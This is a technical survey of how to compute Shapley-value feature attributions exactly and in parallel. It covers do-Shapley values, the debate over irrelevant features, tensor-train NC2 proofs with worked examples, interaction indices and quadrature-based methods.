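Witter and colleagues compute these values exactly by finding coalitions that must have the same value. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, setting $X_3$ blocks every path from $X_1$ and $X_2$ to $Y$, so {3}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} all have the same value. A coalition is *irreducible* if each of its members has a path to $Y$ that avoids the other members. Every coalition has the same value as one irreducible coalition, so the cost depends on the number $r$ of irreducible coalitions. For $d$ variables, $r$ ranges from about $d$, as in a chain, to $2^d$, as when each variable's only arrow points to $Y$.

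Let $X_1$ be 1 with probability 1/2, let $X_2$ match $X_1$ and $X_3$ match $X_2$ with probability 3/4 each, and let $Y = X_3$. At $(1,1,1)$, the coalition values are 1/2 for the empty coalition, 5/8 for $\{X_1\}$, 3/4 for any coalition that contains $X_2$ but not $X_3$, and 1 for any that contains $X_3$. The do-Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are therefore 2/48, 5/48 and 17/48. The interventional value function gives 0, 0 and 1/2 because it accounts only for the last step, $Y = X_3$.

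The algorithm starts from the full set of variables and removes members one at a time, keeping a set only if it is the largest with its value. If the graph has $e$ arrows and evaluating one coalition takes time $T$, the algorithm takes order $r(d + e + T)$ steps, which is polynomial only if $r$ is.

Witter and colleagues learned causal graphs for 156 tabular data sets and found that $r$ was often far below $2^d$. They also tested an estimator that evaluates at most one coalition from each group known to be equivalent. Its error fell to machine precision after $r$ evaluations, while two general-purpose estimators still had visible errors after $2r$. The error tests used data sets small enough to enumerate all coalitions and treated the learned causal models as the truth, so they are good evidence about the computation but not about whether the attributions match real causes.

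An analyst must also know whether the data determine the effects of interventions, since unobserved common causes can prevent this. Witter and colleagues prove that checking the $d$ interventions on single variables is enough. If the data and the graph determine the effects of each one, they also determine the do-Shapley values.

### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values is worthwhile only if they mean what their users think. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can misstate the importance of features, which they judge by logical relevance. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and a feature is *relevant* if it belongs to a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any member is dropped. They show that irrelevant features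 can have nonzero Shapley values, relevant features can have the value zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

The running example has the first problem. At $(0,1,1)$, the value $x_1 = 0$ alone guarantees the prediction 0. Features 2 and 3 are irrelevant, but each still has a Shapley value of 1/24 when the features are independent and uniform.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree with four features in which the irrelevant one has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. The following function has the same property:

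$$f = x_1 \text{ AND (exactly two of } x_2, x_3, x_4 \text{ equal 1)}.$$

At $(1,1,1,1)$ the prediction is 0. The values of features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this prediction, and no smaller set does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. For independent uniform features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is 33/192, and that of each other feature is $-23/192$. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with at least one of these problems exist for any number of features.

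The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how the value is used. Feature 1 has a positive value because the output can be 1 only if $x_1 = 1$, so learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output. This is true as a statement about averages, but it becomes misleading when someone reads the ranking as a list of the features that secured the prediction, as an applicant might well do with an explanation of a refused loan.

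In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the same group (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) replies that the fault lies in the value function, and keeps the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adds that SHAP's value function is unrelated to those used to measure voting power since the 1950s. In a voting game, a coalition either wins or loses. The analogous value function for a prediction is 1 if the coalition is sufficient and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, so its Shapley value is zero. In the four-feature example, the values become 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still object that the usual scores provably lack rigour, and they favour symbolic methods.

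Létoffé and colleagues report that their modified scores stay tractable for some families of classifiers. A mild change replaces the model's output with 1 if the class is the same as for the explained input and 0 if it differs, so the scores no longer depend on how the classes are numbered. For a Boolean model, however, this only flips the sign of the Shapley values or leaves them unchanged, so they are no harder to compute and the misranking remains.

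The sufficiency rule removes the misranking, but it makes Shapley values #P-hard to compute for decision trees, whose conditional values take polynomial time when features are independent. The proof reduces from counting the solutions of a CNF formula without negations, such as ($a$ OR $b$) AND ($b$ OR $c$). It builds a tree whose root tests a new feature $s$ with one value per clause and one spare value. The spare value leads directly to the output 1, and each other value leads to a path that outputs 0 only if all features in its clause are 0. The input to be explained has the spare value for $s$ and 1 for every other feature. A coalition without $s$ is sufficient exactly when it contains a feature from every clause, and any coalition with $s$ is sufficient. The Shapley value of $s$ is therefore 1 minus a weighted count of the formula's solutions. Adding clauses that each contain only one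 new feature changes the weights, and $n+1$ such variants of a formula with $n$ features give enough equations to recover the exact count.

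## The proof that tensor trains can be explained in NC2

Marzouk and colleagues prove that if the model and the feature distribution are both tensor trains, circuits of polynomial size and depth $O(\log^2 n)$, where $n$ is the input size, can compute all the interventional Shapley values. Decision trees, weighted sums of trees, linear regression and linear recurrent networks can be converted into tensor trains quickly enough that the same bound holds for them. Many processors working in parallel can therefore shorten the computation greatly, which a polynomial-time algorithm alone does not guarantee. The algorithm for the interventional Shapley values of weighted automata, for example, reads the features from left to right, and each step seems to need the result of the one before.

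### Tensors, contraction and tensor trains

A vector is a tensor with one index, and a matrix is a tensor with two. A model with $n$ features that take $N$ values each is a tensor with $n$ indices and $N^n$ entries, one for each input. *Contraction* joins two tensors along a shared index: it multiplies the entries that agree on that index and sums over its values. Ordinary matrix multiplication is the simplest case,

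$$(AB)_{ac} = \sum_b A_{ab}B_{bc},$$

where $b$ is the shared index. Each link in a tensor network is a contraction.

In a tensor train, each feature has one small tensor, called its *core*, with an index for the feature's value and a link to the neighbour on each side. Once the value $x_j$ is known, the core of feature $j$ becomes a matrix $A_j(x_j)$, and the prediction is a product of matrices:

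$$f(x) = A_1(x_1)\,A_2(x_2)\cdots A_n(x_n).$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is a number. If the bond dimension (the size of the matrices in between) is $d$, the train stores at most $nNd^2$ numbers instead of $N^n$.

The running example, $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$), is a train of bond dimension 2:

$$A_1(0) = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2(0) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A_3(0) = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

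$$A_1(1) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2(1) = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A_3(1) = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two positions in the row vector work like the states of an automaton. A 1 in the first position means that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ OR $x_3$ is not yet satisfied, and a 1 in the second means that it is satisfied. For the input $(1,0,1)$, multiplying the row $(1,0)$ by the identity matrix leaves it unchanged, and multiplying it by the last column gives 1. For $(1,0,0)$, the result is 0.

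The bond dimension can depend heavily on the order of the features. For the earlier formula that requires at least one 1 in each of $m$ pairs $y_j, z_j$, bond dimension 2 is enough if the two members of each pair are neighbours in the chain. If all the $y$ features come first, the matrices in the middle must record which of them were 0, because the partner of each of those must be 1. Every subset of the $y$ features then leads to a different requirement, and the bond dimension rises to $2^m$. In general, the smallest possible bond dimension at a given point in the chain is the rank of the matrix of predictions that has one row for each setting of the features before that point and one column for each setting of the features after it.

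### A train for the Shapley weights

The proof starts by writing the Shapley formula as one sum over all coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w(i,S)\,v(S).$$

The weight $w(i,S)$ is the usual weight of $S$ without $i$ if $i$ is in $S$, and minus the usual weight of $S$ otherwise. In the running example, $w(1,\{3\}) = -1/6$ and $w(1,\{1,3\}) = 1/6$. The weights and the values are tensors with one binary index per feature, which records whether the feature is present. The weight tensor also has an index for $i$. The Shapley values are the contraction of these tensors over the $n$ binary indices. Each tensor has at least $2^n$ entries, so the proof has to work without writing them out.

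The weight tensor has a train with small bond dimension because a coalition's weight depends only on whether feature $i$ is present and on the number $k$ of other features present. A machine can compute this weight by first reading $i$ and then reading, one feature at a time, whether each feature is present. It stores $i$ and the current count $k$. When it reaches feature $i$, it multiplies by $+1$ if the feature is present and by $-1$ if it is absent. At the end it multiplies by $k!\,(n-1-k)!/n!$. For $n = 3$, $i = 1$ and the coalition {1,3}, the sign is $+1$ and the final count is $k = 1$, so the machine returns $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$. Since $i$ and $k$ can each take $n$ values, the machine has $n^2$ states and the train has bond dimension $n^2$.

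Marzouk and colleagues spread the factorials over the cores instead of applying them at the end. After $j$ features, the product of the factors is $k!\,(n-k-1)!/j!$, apart from the sign. An absent feature $j$ contributes a factor of $1/j$, and a present one contributes $(k+1)/(j(n-k-1))$. In the printed version, the counter $k$ includes feature $i$, so it is one too large whenever $i$ is present. For the coalition of all features, the last step would divide by zero. Letting the counter skip feature $i$ fixes the error and keeps the bond dimension at $n^2$.

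The matrices in this train are sparse. Each state has one successor if the next feature is present and one if it is absent, so at most $2n^2$ of a core's $2n^4$ entries are nonzero. With one processor per nonzero entry, order $n^3$ processors can fill in all the cores at once. A tree of multiplications computes the factorials, so the whole construction takes order $\log n$ time.

### Routers and the value tensor

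Under the interventional value function, a feature takes its value from $x$ if it is present and from a random input if it is absent. For each feature, Marzouk and colleagues introduce a small tensor that encodes this rule, which they describe as a *router*. It has four indices: the feature's value in $x$, whether the feature is present, its value in the random input, and the value that goes into the model. An entry is 1 if the last value is the correct one given the other three indices, and 0 otherwise. For a binary feature, 8 of the 16 entries are 1.

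Contracting the routers with the model and the distribution sums the predictions for all random inputs, weighted by their probabilities, which gives $v(S)$ for every coalition. This construction works for tensor networks of any shape, but the contraction can be #P-hard if the shape is unrestricted.

For trains, the router of feature $j$ is linked only to the $j$-th core of the model and the $j$-th core of the distribution, so the three can merge into one. Let $P_j(u)$ be the matrix of the distribution's train when feature $j$ has the value $u$. For a given input $x$, the merged core consists of two matrices:

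$$\text{present: } A_j(x_j)\otimes\sum_u P_j(u), \qquad \text{absent: } \sum_u A_j(u)\otimes P_j(u).$$

The *Kronecker product* $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix. If the model has bond dimension $d_M$ and the distribution has $d_P$, the merged matrices have size $d_Md_P$.

When the features are independent, $P_j(u)$ is just a probability. The matrix for a present feature is then $A_j(x_j)$, and the matrix for an absent one is the average of the core over the feature's values. In the running example at $(1,1,1)$, the averages are

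$$\bar A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A_3 = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value of {1} is $A_1(1)\,\bar A_2\,\bar A_3 = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot1 = \tfrac34$, as before.

Many distributions with dependent features are also trains. A Markov chain needs a bond dimension equal to the number of values a feature can take, and a hidden Markov model needs one equal to the number of hidden states. A data set with $m$ rows is a train of bond dimension at most $m$, in which each position of the vector tracks one row. Marzouk and colleagues also include Born machines, a type of model from quantum physics whose probabilities are the squared entries of a train, so the bond dimension is the square of that train's.

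The weights also form a train, so their cores can merge with the others in the same way. The result is a train for the Shapley values with $n$ cores and bond dimension $n^2d_Md_P$. If the indices for the values in $x$ stay free, this train contains the Shapley values of every feature for every possible input, and an analyst can explain a particular prediction by fixing these indices.

### Counting the depth

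Explaining a prediction now means multiplying a chain of $n$ matrices. The result doesn't depend on where the brackets go, so tree reduction works for matrices as it does for numbers. It takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds.

In each round, an entry of a product of two $D \times D$ matrices is a sum of $D$ terms. All the multiplications can happen in one step, and a tree of additions then takes $\log_2 D$ steps, rounded up. Here $D = n^2d_Md_P$, so the total depth is of order

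$$\log n\,\bigl(\log n + \log d_M + \log d_P\bigr).$$

For 100 independent features and a model of bond dimension 2, $D$ is 20,000. Each round takes 1 multiplication step and 15 addition steps, so the seven rounds take 112 steps.

Marzouk and colleagues count arithmetic operations and ignore the length of the numbers, while NC2 is defined by circuits that work on bits. The NC2 bound still holds when bits are counted. A circuit can first put all the entries over a common denominator, so that the chain contains only whole numbers. The entries of the product have at most polynomially many bits, because each of the $n$ factors adds only as many bits as its own entries have, plus about $\log D$. Multiplying two $b$-bit numbers means adding $b$ shifted copies of one of them, and sums of many whole numbers have circuits of logarithmic depth. Each round of matrix products therefore still has logarithmic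 depth in gates. Logarithmic-depth circuits are also known for multiplying many whole numbers, which gives the common denominator, and for the division at the end.

### Converting other models into trains

To extend the theorem to other models, Marzouk and colleagues convert each one into a tensor train that computes the same function. These conversions must have low depth, because a conversion that could take any amount of polynomial time could do all the sequential work in advance. For example, it could solve a P-complete problem and then write down a tiny train that outputs the answer, which would not show whether the problem can be solved quickly in parallel.

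The proof for decision trees uses *layered automata*, which have a separate set of states for each position in the input and always move to the next layer. Such an automaton can be written directly as a tensor train, where an entry of the core is 1 if reading the feature's value leads from one state to the other, and 0 otherwise. Each leaf with output 1 gives a rule, and each rule gets its own small automaton that checks it one feature at a time. Running these automata side by side takes a train with diagonal matrices and a bond dimension equal to the number of rules $L$.

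In the running example, the first rule is $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and the second is $x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$ AND $x_3$. The table lists the diagonals, with the first rule in the first position.

| Feature | Diagonal when it is 0 | Diagonal when it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| $x_3$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Multiplying the diagonals entry by entry shows which rules the input satisfies. For $(1,0,1)$ the result is $(0,1)$, so the input satisfies the second rule. An input can satisfy at most one rule, so the sum of the entries is the prediction. For a regression tree, the last step multiplies each entry by its leaf's prediction before adding.

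Once the rules are available, this conversion takes constant time with order $Ln$ processors. Marzouk and colleagues assume that the rules have already been extracted from the tree in polynomial time, but a proof of membership in NC also requires this step to have low depth. A program can list the tests on the path to a leaf by walking from the leaf up to the root, storing only its current position. The extraction therefore needs only logarithmic memory, and such computations are in NC2.

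A weighted sum of trees does not need its own tensor train. Because Shapley values are additive, processors can explain all the trees at the same time and then add the weighted results, which takes 9 more rounds of additions for 500 trees. The proof by Marzouk and colleagues does not cover forests that output the class with the most votes, for which Shapley values are #P-hard to compute. They write that their framework also captures forests that decide by majority vote, but the function they define is a weighted sum.

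Linear regression only needs to carry a running total through the chain. For $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the train is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2x_1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&x_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The theorem adds little in this case, because the closed form $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ takes one subtraction and one multiplication once the means are known.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of $d$ numbers, its hidden state. In a *linear* recurrent network, the new state for a given symbol is a matrix times the old state, plus a constant vector. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to the state lets the matrix include the constant vector, so every symbol corresponds to a matrix of size $d+1$ and the network becomes a tensor train with essentially the same core at every position. For a vocabulary of $N$ symbols, the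 conversion takes time of order $\log N + \log d$. It requires linear updates, so it doesn't work for the many recurrent networks that apply a nonlinear function such as tanh at every step.

Marzouk and colleagues also compile binarized neural networks into trains, though the trains can become exponentially large as the layers get wider.

### Processors and total work

A depth of order $\log^2$ is a poor guide to how long the computation takes on a real machine, and the paper by Marzouk and colleagues reports no experiments. A calculation with a moderate number of features shows how large the gap between depth and actual running time could be.

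With 100 features, the weight train has bond dimension 10,000, so a model of bond dimension 2 with independent features gives matrices that are 20,000 by 20,000. An ordinary dense product of two such matrices takes $20{,}000^3 = 8 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications, and the chain requires 99 products. Much of this work is multiplication by zero, because the feature $i$ being explained never changes along the chain and each matrix therefore consists of 100 separate blocks, each 200 by 200. Multiplying block by block takes $100 \times 200^3 = 8 \times 10^8$ multiplications per product, which is 10,000 times fewer.

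For the contraction, Marzouk and colleagues give a processor count of order $n^5d_Md_P$, which is about $2 \times 10^{10}$ here if the constant is 1. Multiplying general matrices would require a higher power of $d_M$ and $d_P$, but the count would still be polynomial, so the theorem would still hold.

A single processor needs far fewer multiplications if it works from left to right. For each feature $i$ and each count $k$, it keeps a row of two numbers, and at each position it multiplies this row by the two matrices for "present" and "absent". This takes at most $100 \times 100 \times 100 \times 8$, or 8 million, multiplications, which is a millionth of the number in a single dense product. With enough processors to handle all $i$ and $k$ at once, each position takes one multiplication step and two addition steps, so the depth, or longest chain of operations, is about 300. The tree of dense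 products reduces the depth to 112, which is an improvement of less than a factor of three. The advantage grows with $n$. For a million features, the depths would be about 3 million and 840.

A better data structure gives low depth without the extra work. Instead of one large matrix for each stretch of the chain, a program can store a list of small matrices. Entry $k$ is the sum, over all coalitions of $k$ features from the stretch, of the corresponding products. Neighbouring stretches combine by the same rule as the lists at an AND gate in the circuit algorithm. In the running example, features 2 and 3 together have the list

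$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac34\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To explain feature 1, the program multiplies each entry by $A_1(1) - \bar A_1 = (\tfrac12, 0)$, which gives 3/8, 1 and 1/2. With the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the sum is 11/24. In a longer chain, each stretch also has one such list for each of its features, with that feature's core replaced by the difference between "present" and "absent". For 100 features and bond dimension 2, joining all the stretches in pairs still takes only seven rounds, and it uses about 3 million multiplications, fewer than the pass from left to right. The enormous matrices therefore come from how the proof organises the computation, and they don't show that low depth requires enormous work.

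Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, compute the Shapley values from a small number of evaluations of a tensor network, without using the weight train. Their method takes time of order $n\,\mathrm{poly}(\chi) + n^2$, where $\chi$ is the largest rank across any cut of the network.

The printed weight train can also overflow in practice, because its cores contain $(n-1)!$, which exceeds the largest double-precision number once $n$ reaches 172. Placing the complete weight at the end of the chain avoids this, since $k!\,(n-1-k)!/n!$ is at most $1/n$ and a program can compute it from logarithms. The theorem assumes exact fractions and does not cover floating-point accuracy.

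Large bond dimensions in the model or the distribution can also be a problem. For a data set of 1,000 rows, merging all the rows into a single train would multiply the size of the matrices by up to 1,000. Computing the baseline values for all the rows in parallel and averaging them takes less computation and adds only ten rounds of additions. There is no such general remedy for models. Some functions have only trains of exponential size, so a bound that is polynomial in the size of the train does not help. An analyst can approximate such a model with a smaller train, but the exact Shapley values of the approximation are not necessarily close to those of the original.

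### Why a smaller depth is unlikely

Marzouk and colleagues do not discuss whether depth of order $\log^2$ is the best possible. It is probably hard to improve, because a shallower method for computing Shapley values would also give a shallower method for multiplying long chains of matrices. This argument is not in their paper.

Suppose we want the top left entry of the product of $n$ square matrices of whole numbers, $B_1, \dots, B_n$. We build a tensor train on $n$ binary features in which core $j$ is $B_j$ when feature $j$ is 1 and a matrix of zeros when it is 0. We keep only the first row of the first matrix and the first column of the last, so that $f(1,\dots,1)$ is the desired entry. We then compute the Shapley values of this prediction under the distribution that always produces $(0,\dots,0)$, which is a train of bond dimension 1. Every coalition except the full one has the value 0,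 so the Shapley values are all equal. Since $f(0,\dots,0) = 0$, they sum to $f(1,\dots,1)$ by the efficiency property, and each is the desired entry divided by $n$. A circuit for Shapley values can therefore compute this entry of a long matrix product with only one additional multiplication, by $n$.

Multiplying $n$ whole-number matrices of size $n$ is equivalent, up to simple reductions, to computing the determinant of one such matrix. Both problems are in NC2, and no known circuits of two-input gates solve either with a smaller order of depth. Long matrix products also solve the network problem from the first section, because a positive entry in a high enough power of the link matrix means that a path exists. That problem is complete for NL, so an NC1 method for the Shapley values of trains would make NC1, L and NL equal. Most researchers don't expect this, but nobody has ruled it out,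 so the argument is evidence against an NC1 method, not proof that none exists.

The conclusion depends on what counts as one step and on the matrices growing with the number of features. If gates can take any number of inputs and test how many are 1, a matrix product takes constant depth, so the chain takes only order $\log n$ depth. If the bond dimensions of the model and the distribution are fixed, each product of their matrices takes a constant number of arithmetic operations, and computing $f(x)$ takes order $\log n$ steps. The matrices are then large only because of the counter in the weight train, which the integral method in the next section doesn't use.

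### Interactions between features

A Shapley value doesn't show which features act together. Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, extend the tensor method to the *Shapley–Taylor interaction index*, which also gives numbers to groups of up to $k$ features. For a pair $\{a,b\}$ and a coalition $T$ of other features, the joint effect is

$$v(T\cup\{a,b\}) - v(T\cup\{a\}) - v(T\cup\{b\}) + v(T).$$

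Larger groups have a similar expression with alternating signs. The value for a group with fewer than $k$ members is its joint effect at the empty coalition. The value for a group with exactly $k$ members is a weighted sum of its joint effects over all coalitions of the other features, where a coalition of size $t$ has weight $\frac{k}{n}\big/\binom{n-1}{t}$. The values for all groups add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and for $k = 1$ they are the ordinary Shapley values.

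In the running example with $k = 2$, the three single features get 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} get 1/12 each, and {2,3} gets $-1/6$. All six values again sum to 5/8. The pair {2,3} has a negative value because either feature can satisfy the OR, so each adds less when the other is present.

Trains handle joint effects well. As Hasegawa and Okada observe, taking the difference with respect to one feature changes only that feature's core. For the pair {2,3}, the cores of features 2 and 3 become "present" minus "absent", and their product is

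$$\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac14\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by the row for feature 1 gives $-1/8$ if feature 1 is absent and $-1/4$ if it is present. The weights for coalitions of size 0 and 1 are 2/3 and 1/3, so the total is $-1/6$.

Hasegawa and Okada claim that the computation is in NC2 for every fixed $k$ when the model and the distribution are trains. The claim also requires a train of polynomial size for the weights. They assume this in their abstract, but in their January 2026 revision they present it as a consequence of how differences act on trains. That derivation has a gap because one of its formulas leaves out the features outside the group. For the pair {2,3}, the formula would give no weight to any coalition containing feature 1.

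For a fixed group size $k$, the counter from the weight train makes the assumption about the weight tensor unnecessary. For a given group, it counts the present features outside the group, and each absent member of the group contributes a factor of $-1$. This takes $n-k+1$ states, so the weights for one group have a small train. There are only polynomially many groups of size $k$, so processors can treat them all at the same time, and the NC2 claim holds. The model and the distribution still need trains of manageable size, as Hasegawa and Okada acknowledge in their discussion.

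Hasegawa and Okada also derive a lower bound on the number of processors. The number of groups of $k$ features grows as $n^k$, and a program has to write one result for each group, so finishing in order $\log^2 n$ time takes at least order $n^k/\log^2 n$ processors. With 100 features, there are 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Hasegawa and Okada cite order $n^3$ processors as enough for ordinary Shapley values, but in the work of Marzouk and colleagues this figure covers only constructing the weight train, and the contraction takes more.

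## Logarithmic parallel time for models built from products

The weight train in the previous section counts the features present, and this counter makes its matrices $n^2$ times larger. An integral over one variable can replace the counter. If every coalition's value is a product with one factor per feature, the Shapley sum becomes the integral of a single polynomial. With enough processors, evaluating it takes a number of steps proportional to $\log n$.

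### The Shapley weights as an integral

Let every feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley formula requires. Suppose feature $i$ arrives at time $t$. Each other feature has arrived earlier with probability $t$, so the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have done so is $t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}$. Averaging over $t$ gives the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, which is the Shapley weight:

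$$\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}.$$

For $n = 3$, the integrals of $(1-t)^2$, $t(1-t)$ and $t^2$ are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the weights of the running example.

Substituting the integral into the Shapley formula and exchanging it with the sum gives

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 h_i(t)\,dt, \qquad h_i(t) = \sum_{S} t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the expected change in value when $i$ joins a random coalition that contains each of the other features with probability $t$. Guillermo Owen published this representation in 1972. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025) describes how he extended $v$ from coalitions to all lists of $n$ probabilities, where the $j$-th probability is the chance that $j$ is present. The Shapley value of $i$ is the integral of this extension's partial derivative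 with respect to the $i$-th probability, taken along the line where all the probabilities are equal.

The interpolation method for circuits uses the same random coalitions, with $t = z/(1+z)$, but it recovers a separate sum for every coalition size, whereas the integral requires only one number per feature.

### Product games

In a *product game*, feature $j$ contributes a factor $u_j$ if it is present and $a_j$ if it is absent, and $v(S)$ is the product of the $n$ factors. In the random coalition, the expected factor of $j$ is $(1-t)a_j + tu_j$. Since the features join independently, the expected product is the product of the expected factors:

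$$\phi_i = (u_i-a_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl((1-t)a_j+tu_j\bigr)\,dt.$$

The $2^{n-1}$ coalitions have disappeared. What remains is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, already in factored form.

The running example is a difference of two products, $x_1 - x_1(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$. When the features are independent and uniform, each absent feature contributes the average of its factor. At $(1,1,1)$, the factor $x_1$ is 1 when feature 1 is present and 1/2 when it is absent, while $1-x_2$ and $1-x_3$ are 0 when present and 1/2 when absent. Therefore

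$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \tfrac12\Bigl(1-\bigl(\tfrac{1-t}{2}\bigr)^2\Bigr)dt = \tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac1{12}\Bigr) = \tfrac{11}{24}.$$

For feature 2, the product $x_1$ alone contributes nothing, and the other product gives $\tfrac12\int_0^1\tfrac{1+t}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1-t}{2}\,dt = \tfrac1{12}$.

### Exact integration with half as many nodes

A *quadrature rule* replaces an integral by a weighted sum of function values at chosen points called nodes. The *Gauss–Legendre rule* with $m$ nodes is exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$. Its nodes are the roots of the Legendre polynomial $P$ of degree $m$, whose product with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero. Dividing a polynomial $g$ of degree at most $2m-1$ by $P$ gives $g = qP + r$, where $q$ and $r$ have degree below $m$. The term $qP$ integrates to zero and vanishes at every node, so the rule is exact for $g$ if it is exact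 for $r$. The weights are chosen to make the rule exact for all polynomials of degree below $m$, which is possible for any $m$ distinct nodes.

The polynomial of a product game has degree at most $n-1$, so $\lceil n/2\rceil$ nodes are enough. For three features, these are two nodes with weight 1/2 each:

| Node $t$ | $h_1(t)$, exact | $h_1(t)$, decimal |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\sqrt3} \approx 0.2113$ | $\tfrac{11}{24}-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{48}$ | 0.4222 |
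| $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2\sqrt3} \approx 0.7887$ | $\tfrac{11}{24}+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{48}$ | 0.4944 |

The square roots cancel in the average, which is 11/24. Using a single node, at $t = 1/2$, would give 15/32, the Banzhaf value of feature 1. The Banzhaf value is thus the one-node estimate of the Shapley value, and here it is too large by 1/96.

With more nodes, a computer has to round them, because they are irrational in every case that Wei and Wei report, apart from a possible middle node at 1/2. "Exact" then means that the rule adds no error beyond rounding. If the factors are rational, a program can avoid the nodes by multiplying out the polynomial and integrating each term as a fraction, but the numbers become about $n$ times as long as those in the original factors.

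Multiplying out the product can be inaccurate in floating-point arithmetic. Wei and Wei tested a product game with 100 players whose Shapley values lie between 0.0012 and 0.019. The largest error was $1.1\times10^{-15}$ for quadrature with 50 nodes and 0.23 for a method based on the coefficients, which in theory needs order $n\log^2 n$ operations. The coefficients alternate in sign and reach $7.6\times10^{15}$, so cancellation destroys the significant digits.

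### Sharing the products between features

At each node, feature $i$ needs the product of all factors except its own. Computing these products separately takes about $n^2$ multiplications per node. QuadraSHAP, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, computes all of them in order $n$ operations. One version multiplies all the factors once and then divides by the factor of $i$, which fails if that factor is zero. Another multiplies the *prefix*, the product of all factors before $i$, by the *suffix*, the product of all factors after it.

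A parallel machine can compute all prefix products in order $\log n$ rounds with a *scan*. For example, suppose the factors $a, b, c, d$ are the leaves of a binary tree. Going up the tree, the machine computes $ab$ and $cd$. Going down, it gives each node the product of all factors to the left of that node's leaves. The right half receives $ab$, and the four leaves end with the prefixes $1, a, ab, abc$. A mirrored pass gives the suffixes $bcd, cd, d, 1$. Multiplying the prefix and suffix at each leaf yields $bcd, acd, abd, abc$, each missing one factor.

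With $m$ nodes, the total work is of order $nm$, or $n^2$ if the result has to be exact. All nodes can run at the same time, and a tree of additions combines their results, so the parallel time is of order $\log n$. For 100 features and 50 nodes, I count 25 steps: 2 to form the factors, 14 to go up and down the product tree, and 9 to combine the products, apply the weights and add up the nodes.

Long products can leave the range of floating-point numbers. For example, the product of 1,100 factors of 1/2 is too small for double precision and becomes zero. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore store each product as the logarithm of its absolute value, its sign and its number of zero factors. To combine two products, the program adds the logarithms, multiplies the signs and adds the zero counts. This prevents underflow within the product but does not remove rounding errors, which Wei and Wei estimate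 at about machine precision times the absolute value of the logarithm.

The $O(\log n)$ bound also assumes that the nodes and weights are available. Wei and Wei point out that the standard Golub–Welsch algorithm computes them sequentially, which would exceed the bound. Newer formulas give each node independently, and the nodes can also be read from a table, since they depend only on $m$.

### An error bound that allows fewer nodes

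With fewer than $\lceil n/2\rceil$ nodes, the rule is usually inexact, but the error can be tiny. Let $M_j$ be the larger of $|u_j|$ and $|a_j|$. Mohammadi and colleagues bound the error through two quantities that a program can compute from the factors. One is the product $\Pi_i$ of the $M_j$ of all features except $i$, which measures the scale of the products. The other measures how much the factors change, relative to their size, between absent and present:

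$$\Lambda_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{|u_j-a_j|}{M_j}.$$

For every $\rho > 1$, the error with $m$ nodes is at most

$$|u_i-a_i|\;\Pi_i\;\frac{32}{15}\,\frac{e^{\Lambda_i\delta}\,\rho^{-2m}}{1-\rho^{-2}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\rho+\rho^{-1}-2}{4}.$$

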